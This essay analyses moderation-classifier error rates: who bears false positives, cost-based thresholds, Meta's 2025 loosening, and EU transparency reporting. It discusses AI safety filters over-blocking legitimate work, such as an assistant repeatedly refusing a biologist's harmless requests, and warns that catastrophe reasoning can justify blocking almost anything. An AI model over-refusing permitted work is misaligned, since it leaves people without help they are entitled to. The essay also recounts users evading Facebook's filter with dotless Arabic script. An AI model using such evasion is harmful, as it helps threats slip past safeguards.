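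Altered spelling is another response. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, many Arab users believed that Facebook was removing posts in support of Palestinians. Some began writing in an ancient form of Arabic script without dots, which the software could not read, as *Who Should Set the Standards?* recounts. Someone who does this every day without much thought has normalised the errors and treats the filter like a known pothole. But activists were also urging people to give Facebook's app one-star reviews, and its rating in the Google Play Store fell from 4.0 to 2.3 in less than a month. Some of the people who changed their spelling may have been as angry as ever. (People who write threats can omit the dots too, so a filter that drives harmless users to a disguise may also teach it to harmful ones.)

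Some users respond to repeated mistakes with something close to resignation, and censor themselves. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which about 43% of Black users felt anxious about discussing race publicly online. Some kept their experiences of racism private. Others reported being locked out of Facebook for hours or days after describing them, which users call "Facebook Jail". Fear of harassment also keeps people quiet, so the 43% does not measure the effect of moderation alone. *Lost in Moderation* cites interviews by Heung and colleagues in which disabled creators described censoring themselves and withdrawing from platforms after wrongful removals.

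Platform data can show that people write less, but not which posts they held back. In the Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, deleting a comment reduced what its author wrote over the following week by about a third. Some of the missing comments would have broken the rules, and Facebook would welcome their loss, but it should worry about the others, which would have been harmless.

Users who leave a platform because of its mistakes have not forgiven it. But the evidence on leaving is thin, and it is mostly about what users intend to do. Jhaver and colleagues, for instance, asked Reddit users whether they expected to post again, but nobody checked whether they did.

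### Errors that fall on the same people

Even with a low false-positive rate, a moderation system will eventually wrongly flag most active users. If errors are independent, someone who writes 100 harmless posts has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once if the false-positive rate is 1% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a more than 99% chance if it is 5%.

| Wrongful flags in 100 harmless posts | Chance at a 1% rate | Chance at a 5% rate |
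|---|---|---|
| At least one | 63% | 99% |
| At least three | 8% | 88% |
| At least five | 0.3% | 56% |

A single wrongful flag is compatible with either rate, so a user can reasonably blame it on bad luck. Five are harder to explain that way, because they would almost never happen to someone who faced a 1% rate.

An average error rate can hide such differences, as it could for biologists using Fable. Suppose that 10% of users face a 5.5% false-positive rate and everyone else faces 0.5%. If all users post equally often, the platform's overall rate is 1%. But after 100 harmless posts each, users in the first group would have an average of 5.5 wrongful flags, while most other users would have none.

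Several studies suggest that moderation errors affect some groups more than others. According to *Who Should Set the Standards?*, a 2021 study by Haimson and colleagues found that political conservatives, transgender people and Black people had posts and accounts moderated more often than other users. More removals do not necessarily mean more mistakes, since groups may also differ in how often they break the rules. Gunturi and colleagues, also citing earlier research, make the narrower claim that transgender and Black users are more likely to lose posts that broke no rule.

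In 2024, *Lost in Moderation* tested five commercial moderation services with about five million queries, using four collections of text that people had already labelled. The table gives results for Civil Comments, which consists of longer and mostly explicit comments, and ToxiGen, a partly computer-generated collection of hateful statements that avoid slurs.

| Service | Harmless text flagged, Civil Comments | Hateful text missed, Civil Comments | Hateful text missed, ToxiGen |
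|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 51.9% |
| Google Cloud | 58.4% | 1.8% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 75.4% |

(OpenAI's last figure may be a misprint, because the accuracy reported alongside it implies a miss rate of about 54%.)

The differences between groups were sometimes very large. In one ToxiGen test of 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385, which must include at least 185 of the harmless ones. The researchers found that the services flagged too many reclaimed slurs, replies that challenged hate speech, and posts about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. All five also missed much of the subtler hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people.

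These services have probably changed since 2024, and a customer can choose a different threshold. The audit also measured errors in posts *about* each group, not posts *by* its members. Members probably write about their own group more than others do, which would expose them to more of the errors, but the audit did not test this.

*Who Should Set the Standards?* used 448 of the removed posts that Arab Facebook users submitted during the 2021 fighting. Most were about the conflict. Ten Arab annotators each judged every post against Facebook's rules, without knowing that it came from Facebook or had been removed. They found no violation in 59.4% of the 4,480 judgements. For 53% of the posts, at least seven of the ten found no violation, and for 33%, at least seven found one.

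Annotators mostly agreed that posts containing hate speech against Jews broke the rules, so they were not simply excusing their own side. But 41% of the posts concerned Palestinian militant groups, such as Hamas, and their leaders. Facebook prohibits praise of organisations it considers dangerous, and may have applied that rule more broadly than the annotators did. Volunteers also chose which posts to submit, and the study had no comparable set of Hebrew posts, so it cannot give a false-positive rate for Arabic or show that Arabic speakers fared worse than others. It does show that many people who felt wronged would have found that others in their community agreed with them. Of the participants, 93% called Facebook highly biased.

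Members of a group that is repeatedly affected by moderation errors have good reason not to treat them as bad luck. They can compare experiences and find that the same words set off the filter for all of them. Until 2024, for example, Facebook banned posts containing "shahid", the Arabic word for martyr. A rule like that repeatedly affects Arabic speakers and hardly anyone else.

Under strict filtering, users are also supposed to see less abuse in exchange for tolerating some wrongful flags. This trade fails for people who get more wrongful flags and also see more of the abuse that filters miss. Gunturi and colleagues explain how this can happen. A post that describes a racist remark shares much of its subject and wording with the remark itself, so a classifier can flag the victim's description and miss the original insult. They trained a model that told the two apart with 95.4% accuracy.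 Sorting a curated collection into two types is much easier than finding either type among millions of other posts, but the result suggests that the confusion is not inevitable.

Repeated false positives make an innocent person look like a repeat offender. Respondents to the misinformation survey by Kozyreva and colleagues were much more willing to suspend an account for a repeat offence, which is sensible if each offence is real. But if a classifier keeps wrongly flagging someone's dialect, the fifth flag may bring a harsher penalty than the first even though it is no better evidence of guilt.

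### What a fall in complaints can mean

If complaints about wrongful flags fall by half, the platform's classifier may have improved, or users may have come to accept its errors, lost hope of correcting them, or left. A drop in appeals can have the same causes.

Users leaving can even lower the true false-positive rate. In the example above, if everyone in the tenth of users with a 5.5% rate left, the platform's overall rate would fall from 1% to 0.5%. An accurate audit of current posts would show that the rate had halved, although the classifier had not changed. Self-censorship and altered spellings can have a similar effect, because the harmless posts most likely to set off the classifier no longer reach it.

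To separate these explanations, a platform could follow the same people for a year, including those who leave. It might recruit 20,000 active users at random, plus extra members of communities whose language its classifier handles badly, and ask for permission to contact them outside the platform. The study would then have four parts:

- Reviewers who don't know the classifier's decisions, and who understand the dialects involved, label an archive of posts that participants wrote before the study. Each month, the platform runs its current classifier on this same archive.
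- Reviewers also label a random sample of each month's new posts, to estimate how many wrongful flags each participant receives.
- A short monthly survey asks participants which flags they know about, whether they think them wrong, how far they trust the platform, and whether they have reworded or withheld a post.
- In randomly chosen months, participants get the one-click appeal proposed earlier as a test for resignation, and can use it against any past decision.

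The archive is the most important part. Nobody can leave it or censor it, so fewer mistakes on it mean the classifier has improved.

| Reason complaints fell | Errors on the archive | When an easy review is available | What participants report or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better accuracy | Fall | Few requests | They notice fewer mistakes |
| Acceptance | No change | Few requests | They know of mistakes, but their trust and posting hold steady |
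| Despair | No change | Many requests | They withhold posts and expect complaints to fail |
| Departure | No change | Few requests from those who remain | They stop posting, and say afterwards that mistakes were a reason |

Several of these could happen at once, and the study would show roughly how much each contributed. Participants might behave differently because they know researchers are watching, so the platform should compare their posting and complaints with those of similar users outside the study. The platform would not have to make mistakes on purpose, because at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 1,600 of the 20,000 participants would receive at least three wrongful flags in their first 100 harmless posts. That is enough to compare them with participants who received one or none.

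## What error rates a safety tool can justify

An operator that knew exactly how its users react to mistakes would still have to decide how many to accept. The standard rule in decision theory is to act on an item only if acting has a lower expected loss than leaving it alone.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a post has a probability p of being harmful. Acting on it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and leaving it up is a mistake with probability p. Let C_FP be the loss from a false positive compared with correctly leaving a harmless post alone, and C_FN the loss from a miss compared with correctly flagging a harmful post. Acting costs less on average when

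(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the system should act on anything that is more likely than not to be harmful. In the survey by Lammerts and colleagues, false positives were weighted at 53.01 and false negatives at 46.23 on the magnitude scale, so the system should act when the probability of harm is above about 53%. Their slider scores give a threshold of just under 50%. If correct decisions earn no credit, the magnitude scores give a threshold of 37%.

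Participants in that survey judged a platform that only ranked posts lower in the feed. Harsher actions do more damage when they are wrong, so they need stronger evidence. Only the first ratio in the table comes from data, and the others are illustrations.

| Action | Cost of a wrongful action, if a miss costs 1 | Act above this probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a post lower | 1.15 | 53% |
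| Removing a post | 2 | 67% |
| Banning an account | 10 | 91% |
| Reporting someone to the police | 100 | 99% |
| Blocking an AI request that might help someone build a weapon | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

One classifier could supply the probabilities for all of these actions, but each action needs its own threshold. A 70% chance of harm could justify removing a post but not banning the user.

The harm from a miss also depends on what else the operator can do. Once a platform has removed a post, banning its author prevents only the harm from later posts, so C_FN for the ban should count only that harm. Discord's intended procedure of pausing uploads while staff check a flagged image makes sense because a short pause protects other users nearly as well as a ban and does far less harm to an innocent person.

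A threshold for reports to the police is harder to set because a delay may leave a child in danger. If a miss does as much harm as a false accusation, the formula gives a threshold of 50% certainty, which would mean accusing many innocent people. A quick human check is better than either reporting automatically at 50% or waiting for 99%. Meta sent the US clearing house more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation in the last quarter of 2025. An error rate of 1% would mean more than 26,000 mistaken reports.

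The formula works only with real probabilities. A classifier's score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm only if about 90% of the items with that score are harmful. The operator has to check this by labelling samples, which is difficult at very low thresholds. To be reasonably confident that fewer than one in 10,000 requests of a given kind are harmful, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 and find none harmful.

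The threshold also applies to the least certain item the system acts on, so average precision can mislead. In the worked example from the first section, the lower threshold adds 16,850 flags, of which only 2,000 (12%) are correct. These extra flags are worth having only if a miss is more than about 7.4 times as harmful as a wrongful flag. An operator who looked only at the overall precision of 31% would overestimate their value.

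When the possible harm is a catastrophe, the threshold for blocking depends almost entirely on a guess about how bad the catastrophe would be. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the threshold is 0.1%, and if it does a million times as much, the threshold is 0.0001%. Anthropic's wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5 follows this reasoning, but the same reasoning could justify blocking almost anything if someone imagines a big enough disaster. Operators can limit this by counting only the harm that a block would prevent, which is very little if a textbook would have given the same help.

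### What a rate means for one person

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% causes repeated errors for people who use a service heavily. Someone who posts, comments or sends requests 6,000 times a year, or about 16 times a day, would have six harmless actions blocked.

| False-positive rate | Wrongful blocks per 6,000 harmless actions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 60 a year |
| 0.1% | 6 a year |
| 0.01% | About one every 20 months |
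| 0.001% | About one every 17 years |

Users might not notice if a platform wrongly hid six of their comments in a year, but most would leave if it wrongly suspended them six times. If active users each take 6,000 harmless actions a year, a platform that wants to wrongly ban at most one in 1,000 of them annually can make only one such mistake per 6 million harmless actions.

Discord's faulty bans affected about one in 24,000 monthly users over two months and would have met that limit even if they had continued for a year. A low error rate alone therefore does not make wrongful bans acceptable.

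Meta's published figures imply far fewer mistakes per person than the 0.1% example. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives at least 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Spread over the 3 billion people who use Meta's platforms, that is about one wrongful removal per person every 14 years. The rate is probably much higher for people who post every day, since most people post little, and for people whose language the classifiers handle badly.

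### When no threshold is good enough

A classifier may not reach the accuracy the formula requires. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested this on Twitter posts from a single day in September 2022. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, with three judging each one. On average, 0.29% were hateful.

No threshold gave both high precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and high recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets only by wrongly flagging a great many others. Newer models may do better, but the human annotators agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful, and this limits how well any model can match their labels. Many of the wrongly flagged tweets used abusive language without attacking a protected group, or quoted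 hate speech without endorsing it.

The best classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. By a rough calculation, only one in 22 of these high-scoring tweets was hateful, so removing them all automatically could not be justified at a threshold of 53%. But a moderator reading them would find hateful tweets about 16 times as often as in a random sample. If missing a hateful tweet is 50 times as bad as having to check a tweet, and the moderator judges correctly, any tweet with more than a 2% chance of being hateful is worth checking.

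Tonneau and colleagues estimated what human review would cost Twitter. In their simulation, the moderators that Twitter reported having could prevent about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of this engagement in English would have cost around 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. When an operator blames its errors on the limits of AI, those errors may therefore reflect how much it chose to spend on human moderators.

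### Meta's decision to accept more misses

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would catch less of the harmful content on its platforms in order to remove less of the harmless content. Truth on the Market (2025), a law and economics blog, quotes him as calling this a trade-off and saying that Meta would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content". According to a summary by Tech Policy Press, automated filters would look only for illegal and high-severity violations, and Meta would act on milder ones only after a user reported them.

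Meta had estimated that 10–20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company raised the thresholds of some automated systems, switched off others that made too many mistakes, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. It continued to proactively hide bullying from teenagers, which fits the formula if missed bullying harms teenagers more than adults.

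Meta halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States within a quarter. The table compares the later figures with those for one type of harmful content on Facebook.

| Period | Wrongful removals | Share of Facebook views that were of violent and graphic content |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of Meta's removals in December | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes halved | About 0.09% |
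| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of Facebook removals | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% of Facebook removals | 0.20–0.21% |

Violent and graphic content has roughly tripled as a share of views, but the higher thresholds are only one of several causes. Meta attributed the first rise partly to its work on reducing mistakes and partly to people sharing more of this content. It attributed the figure for the third quarter of 2025 largely to changes in how reviewers labelled samples, and the rise in 2026 to real-world events. The share fell in late 2025 after Meta adjusted its detection technology, which suggests that its settings do affect how much of this content people see.

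Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose only slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. The digital rights organisation SMEX argues that such figures are misleading, because Meta now measures violations against the looser rules it adopted in January 2025. Posts that the old rules prohibited but the new ones allow no longer count as harmful content.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in mistakes came from better classification. Particle.news reports that weekly mistakes fell by more than 90% worldwide, yet the share of removals that were wrong only fell from 10–20% to around 10%. Both can be true only if Meta cut its removals by at least 80%. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* gives much smaller declines in removals between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025: 54% for hateful conduct, 35% for bullying and harassment, and 16%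 for spam. The measures probably cover different things, since the December estimate left out Meta's actions against large spam attacks.

Spam can also distort the overall precision figure. In *False Positive Volume* (2025), Meta says it acts on hundreds of millions of spam items on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removed 300 million items for spam with 93% precision and 5 million for violence and incitement with 60% precision. Overall precision would be about 92%, even though two in five removals for violence and incitement were wrong. Meta therefore counts false positives separately for each type of harm before adding them up.

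A better classifier can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of Facebook views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, after Meta used large language models to find content it had been missing. Facebook's overall precision stayed at around 91%, although precision for nudity alone may have changed.

Meta's reports do not measure how users feel about the new balance. Appeals fell in early 2025, but a company that removes less should receive fewer appeals even if its users are no happier.

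*More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025) reports a survey of 7,032 users of Meta's platforms in 86 countries. Of these, 72% thought harmful content targeting protected groups had increased since January, 92% felt less protected from it, and 77% felt less safe expressing themselves. The researchers worked for groups that campaign for women's and LGBTQ rights, and they recruited respondents through such groups' mailing lists and social media. They acknowledge that the results do not represent all Meta users. Some questions described the changes as "rollbacks", which may have encouraged negative answers.

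The survey covered harmful content but not wrongful removals, so it cannot show whether respondents valued having fewer of their own posts removed. Some may have benefited from this. EFF welcomed Meta's admission that its automated systems had made mistakes, and pointed to reports that some of these systems had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. People who posted such content could have lost harmless posts under the old thresholds and then seen more abuse under the new ones.

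### What European law requires platforms to publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their use of automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The largest platforms must break down these indicators by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard templates and reporting periods to make the reports comparable. The largest platforms first had to use the templates for the second half of 2025.

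Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the results from eight platforms:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
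| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Accuracy here normally means the share of all decisions that are correct. This measure is nearly useless when harmful content is rare. The filter in the first section's example is 97.9% accurate, but a filter that flags nothing would be 99% accurate. Facebook can therefore report 100% accuracy, presumably after rounding, while its systems miss almost half the harmful content.

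The platforms also seem to have tested their systems on very different material. If TikTok used the standard definitions and the same items for all three measures, roughly 95% or more of them must have been harmful. The equivalent share on Facebook is at most about 1%. TikTok may have tested mainly content that its system had already flagged, which would make a high recall easy to report.

Snapchat's figures for precision (94%), recall (95%) and accuracy (84%) cannot all describe the same items. With that precision and recall, a system that faces 100 harmful items catches 95, misses 5 and wrongly flags about 6 harmless ones. Even if the test contained no other harmless items, the system would classify 95 of the 106 items correctly, an accuracy of about 90%, which is higher than the 84% Snapchat reported.

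Comparisons by language are even harder. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest provided no breakdown. Even complete figures for every official language would leave out Arabic, which many people in the EU speak.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that the rules do not specify how a platform must calculate accuracy. A platform could have reviewers check a random sample, or it could report the share of decisions that nobody overturned on appeal. A platform using the second method could raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more appeals. Platforms must describe their method, so readers can at least look for this problem.

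The law also does not require platforms to set a target error rate in advance. A platform that has not set one can report any error rate without breaking a commitment. Agarwal and colleagues, who work for Meta, propose that platforms declare a maximum error rate and outsiders then check it against successful appeals.

Appeals can show the minimum error rate, but not the full rate. Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, makes a million removals and later reverses 47,000 of them. If all the reversals were justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. Even if a third of the reversals were unjustified, the platform would still have broken its promise. This reasoning holds even though people who appeal are unrepresentative, because mistakes that nobody appealed can only raise the total.

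The method cannot show that a platform kept its promise, and a platform can avoid failing by setting a lax target or refusing appeals. But reversals are plentiful. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own procedures and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Figures for individual platforms and types of decision would be far more useful here than the combined total.

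### Whether users' tolerance should set the rate

Better reporting would show how many errors a platform makes, but someone would still have to decide how many are acceptable. According to Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), who analysed the EU's AI Act, even measuring accuracy involves value judgements about which errors to prioritise and how to distribute the risks. In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, Feerst warns against mistaking disagreement about what counts as hate speech for an accuracy problem.

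A company could let users decide what error rate is acceptable by adjusting its thresholds until most of them found the errors tolerable. Users bear the false positives, so they know better than the company how much it hurts to lose an account or an afternoon's work. A company left to itself will tend to focus on its own losses. It may remove too much if it fears fines and bad publicity, or too little if moderators are expensive and divisive posts keep people on the site.

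When a moderation tool misses harmful content, the people hurt may not be users of the platform. Tonneau and colleagues cite research linking online hate to attacks on refugees in Germany and to the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. Someone could be a victim of such violence and never have had a social media account. Likewise, if an AI assistant helped someone make a biological weapon, hardly any of the people at risk would have agreed to the assistant's error rate.

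A supporter of user tolerance could reply that the operator should survey the wider public too. This would work fairly well for insults and harassment, which most people can picture. Members of the public can also say how bad a rare disaster would be, but they can't know how much a particular filter reduces its probability. That estimate has to come from people who have tested the filter, preferably including some who don't work for the company.

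Users may also tolerate errors because they see no point in complaining. If silence counted as permission, an operator could justify a higher error rate by making complaints useless. One remedy is to count tolerance only when users know about the errors, can appeal easily and can move to another service. Tolerance under those conditions is much better evidence, but few operators have tried to measure it. Some users, such as Nextdoor's, may also have no comparable service to move to.

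A survey of current users also leaves out those who quit over the errors. An operator could instead sample from everyone who had an account a year earlier. That sample would still miss people who never joined because they had heard about the bans, but a survey of the general public could reach some of them.

Even in a perfect survey, a majority could accept errors that fall on other people. Suppose 95% of users never have a post wrongly removed and the other 5% lose one every week. The 95% could sincerely call the system excellent. Their answers would be a reason to keep the filter, but would not justify leaving the other 5% without a remedy.

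Users' reactions are therefore most useful for estimating how much harm a false positive does (C_FP). They show how much worse a suspension is than a hidden comment, and how much a fallback or a quick appeal helps. They are much weaker evidence of the harm from a false negative (C_FN) when that harm falls on outsiders. An operator can use users' reactions to help estimate both values in the formula without treating users' consent as decisive.

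If people won't tolerate a strict filter and move to a service with weaker safeguards, some of the harmful requests move too, so the filter prevents less harm than its designers expected. The operator should then use a lower C_FN, the weight given to a missed harmful request, which raises the threshold for blocking. This argument has limits, since every company could cite its competitors as a reason to relax its safeguards.

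### Limits per person and per group

An operator can protect people who suffer more than their share of errors by setting limits alongside the threshold. For example, it might promise that once a user has had three confirmed wrongful removals in a year, a human must approve any further action against them.

The amount of review such a promise requires depends on the classifier's false-positive rate. If errors are independent, about 94% of people who take 6,000 harmless actions a year would reach the limit at a rate of 0.1%, so moderators would review flags against nearly all active users. At 0.01%, only about 2% would reach it. The promise would give the operator a strong reason to improve the classifier, and the extra review would go to people whom the classifier repeatedly misjudges.

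Someone planning to cause harm could post harmless material that sets off the filter, to earn the extra protection. The promise should therefore lead to human review and never to exemption. Dangerous posts might stay up longer as a result, so the operator could hide the most serious ones until a moderator reviews them.

The operator could also set a limit for groups, such as requiring that no language or dialect have more than twice the average false-positive rate. To check this, it would need reviewers who understand the dialect and a large sample of harmless posts. With 20,000 posts, a rate of 0.1% should produce about 20 mistakes and a rate of 0.2% about 40, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart fairly reliably. Smaller communities may not produce enough posts for this test and would need individual limits instead.

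An operator could meet a limit on wrongful removals for a group by raising the removal threshold for that group's language. The classifier would then remove fewer harmless posts but miss more abuse, much of it aimed at the same people. The operator should therefore also limit missed abuse for each group. If a classifier cannot meet both limits in some language, the operator should use it there to rank posts for moderators, not to remove them automatically.

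When a single miss could be catastrophic, a company can't always meet these limits by changing the threshold. If an AI assistant keeps blocking a biologist's harmless requests, the biologist can reasonably demand a practical way to prove who they are, or free use of a fallback that can do most of the same work, but not that the company let dangerous requests through.

Giving every group the same protection also takes more moderators for some groups than for others. In the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, about 1,000 moderators could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets in German, but a comparable result in Arabic took at least ten times as many, partly because of the number of tweets and partly because the classifiers performed badly in Arabic. A platform that gave both languages the same number of moderators would leave Arabic speakers exposed to far more hate.
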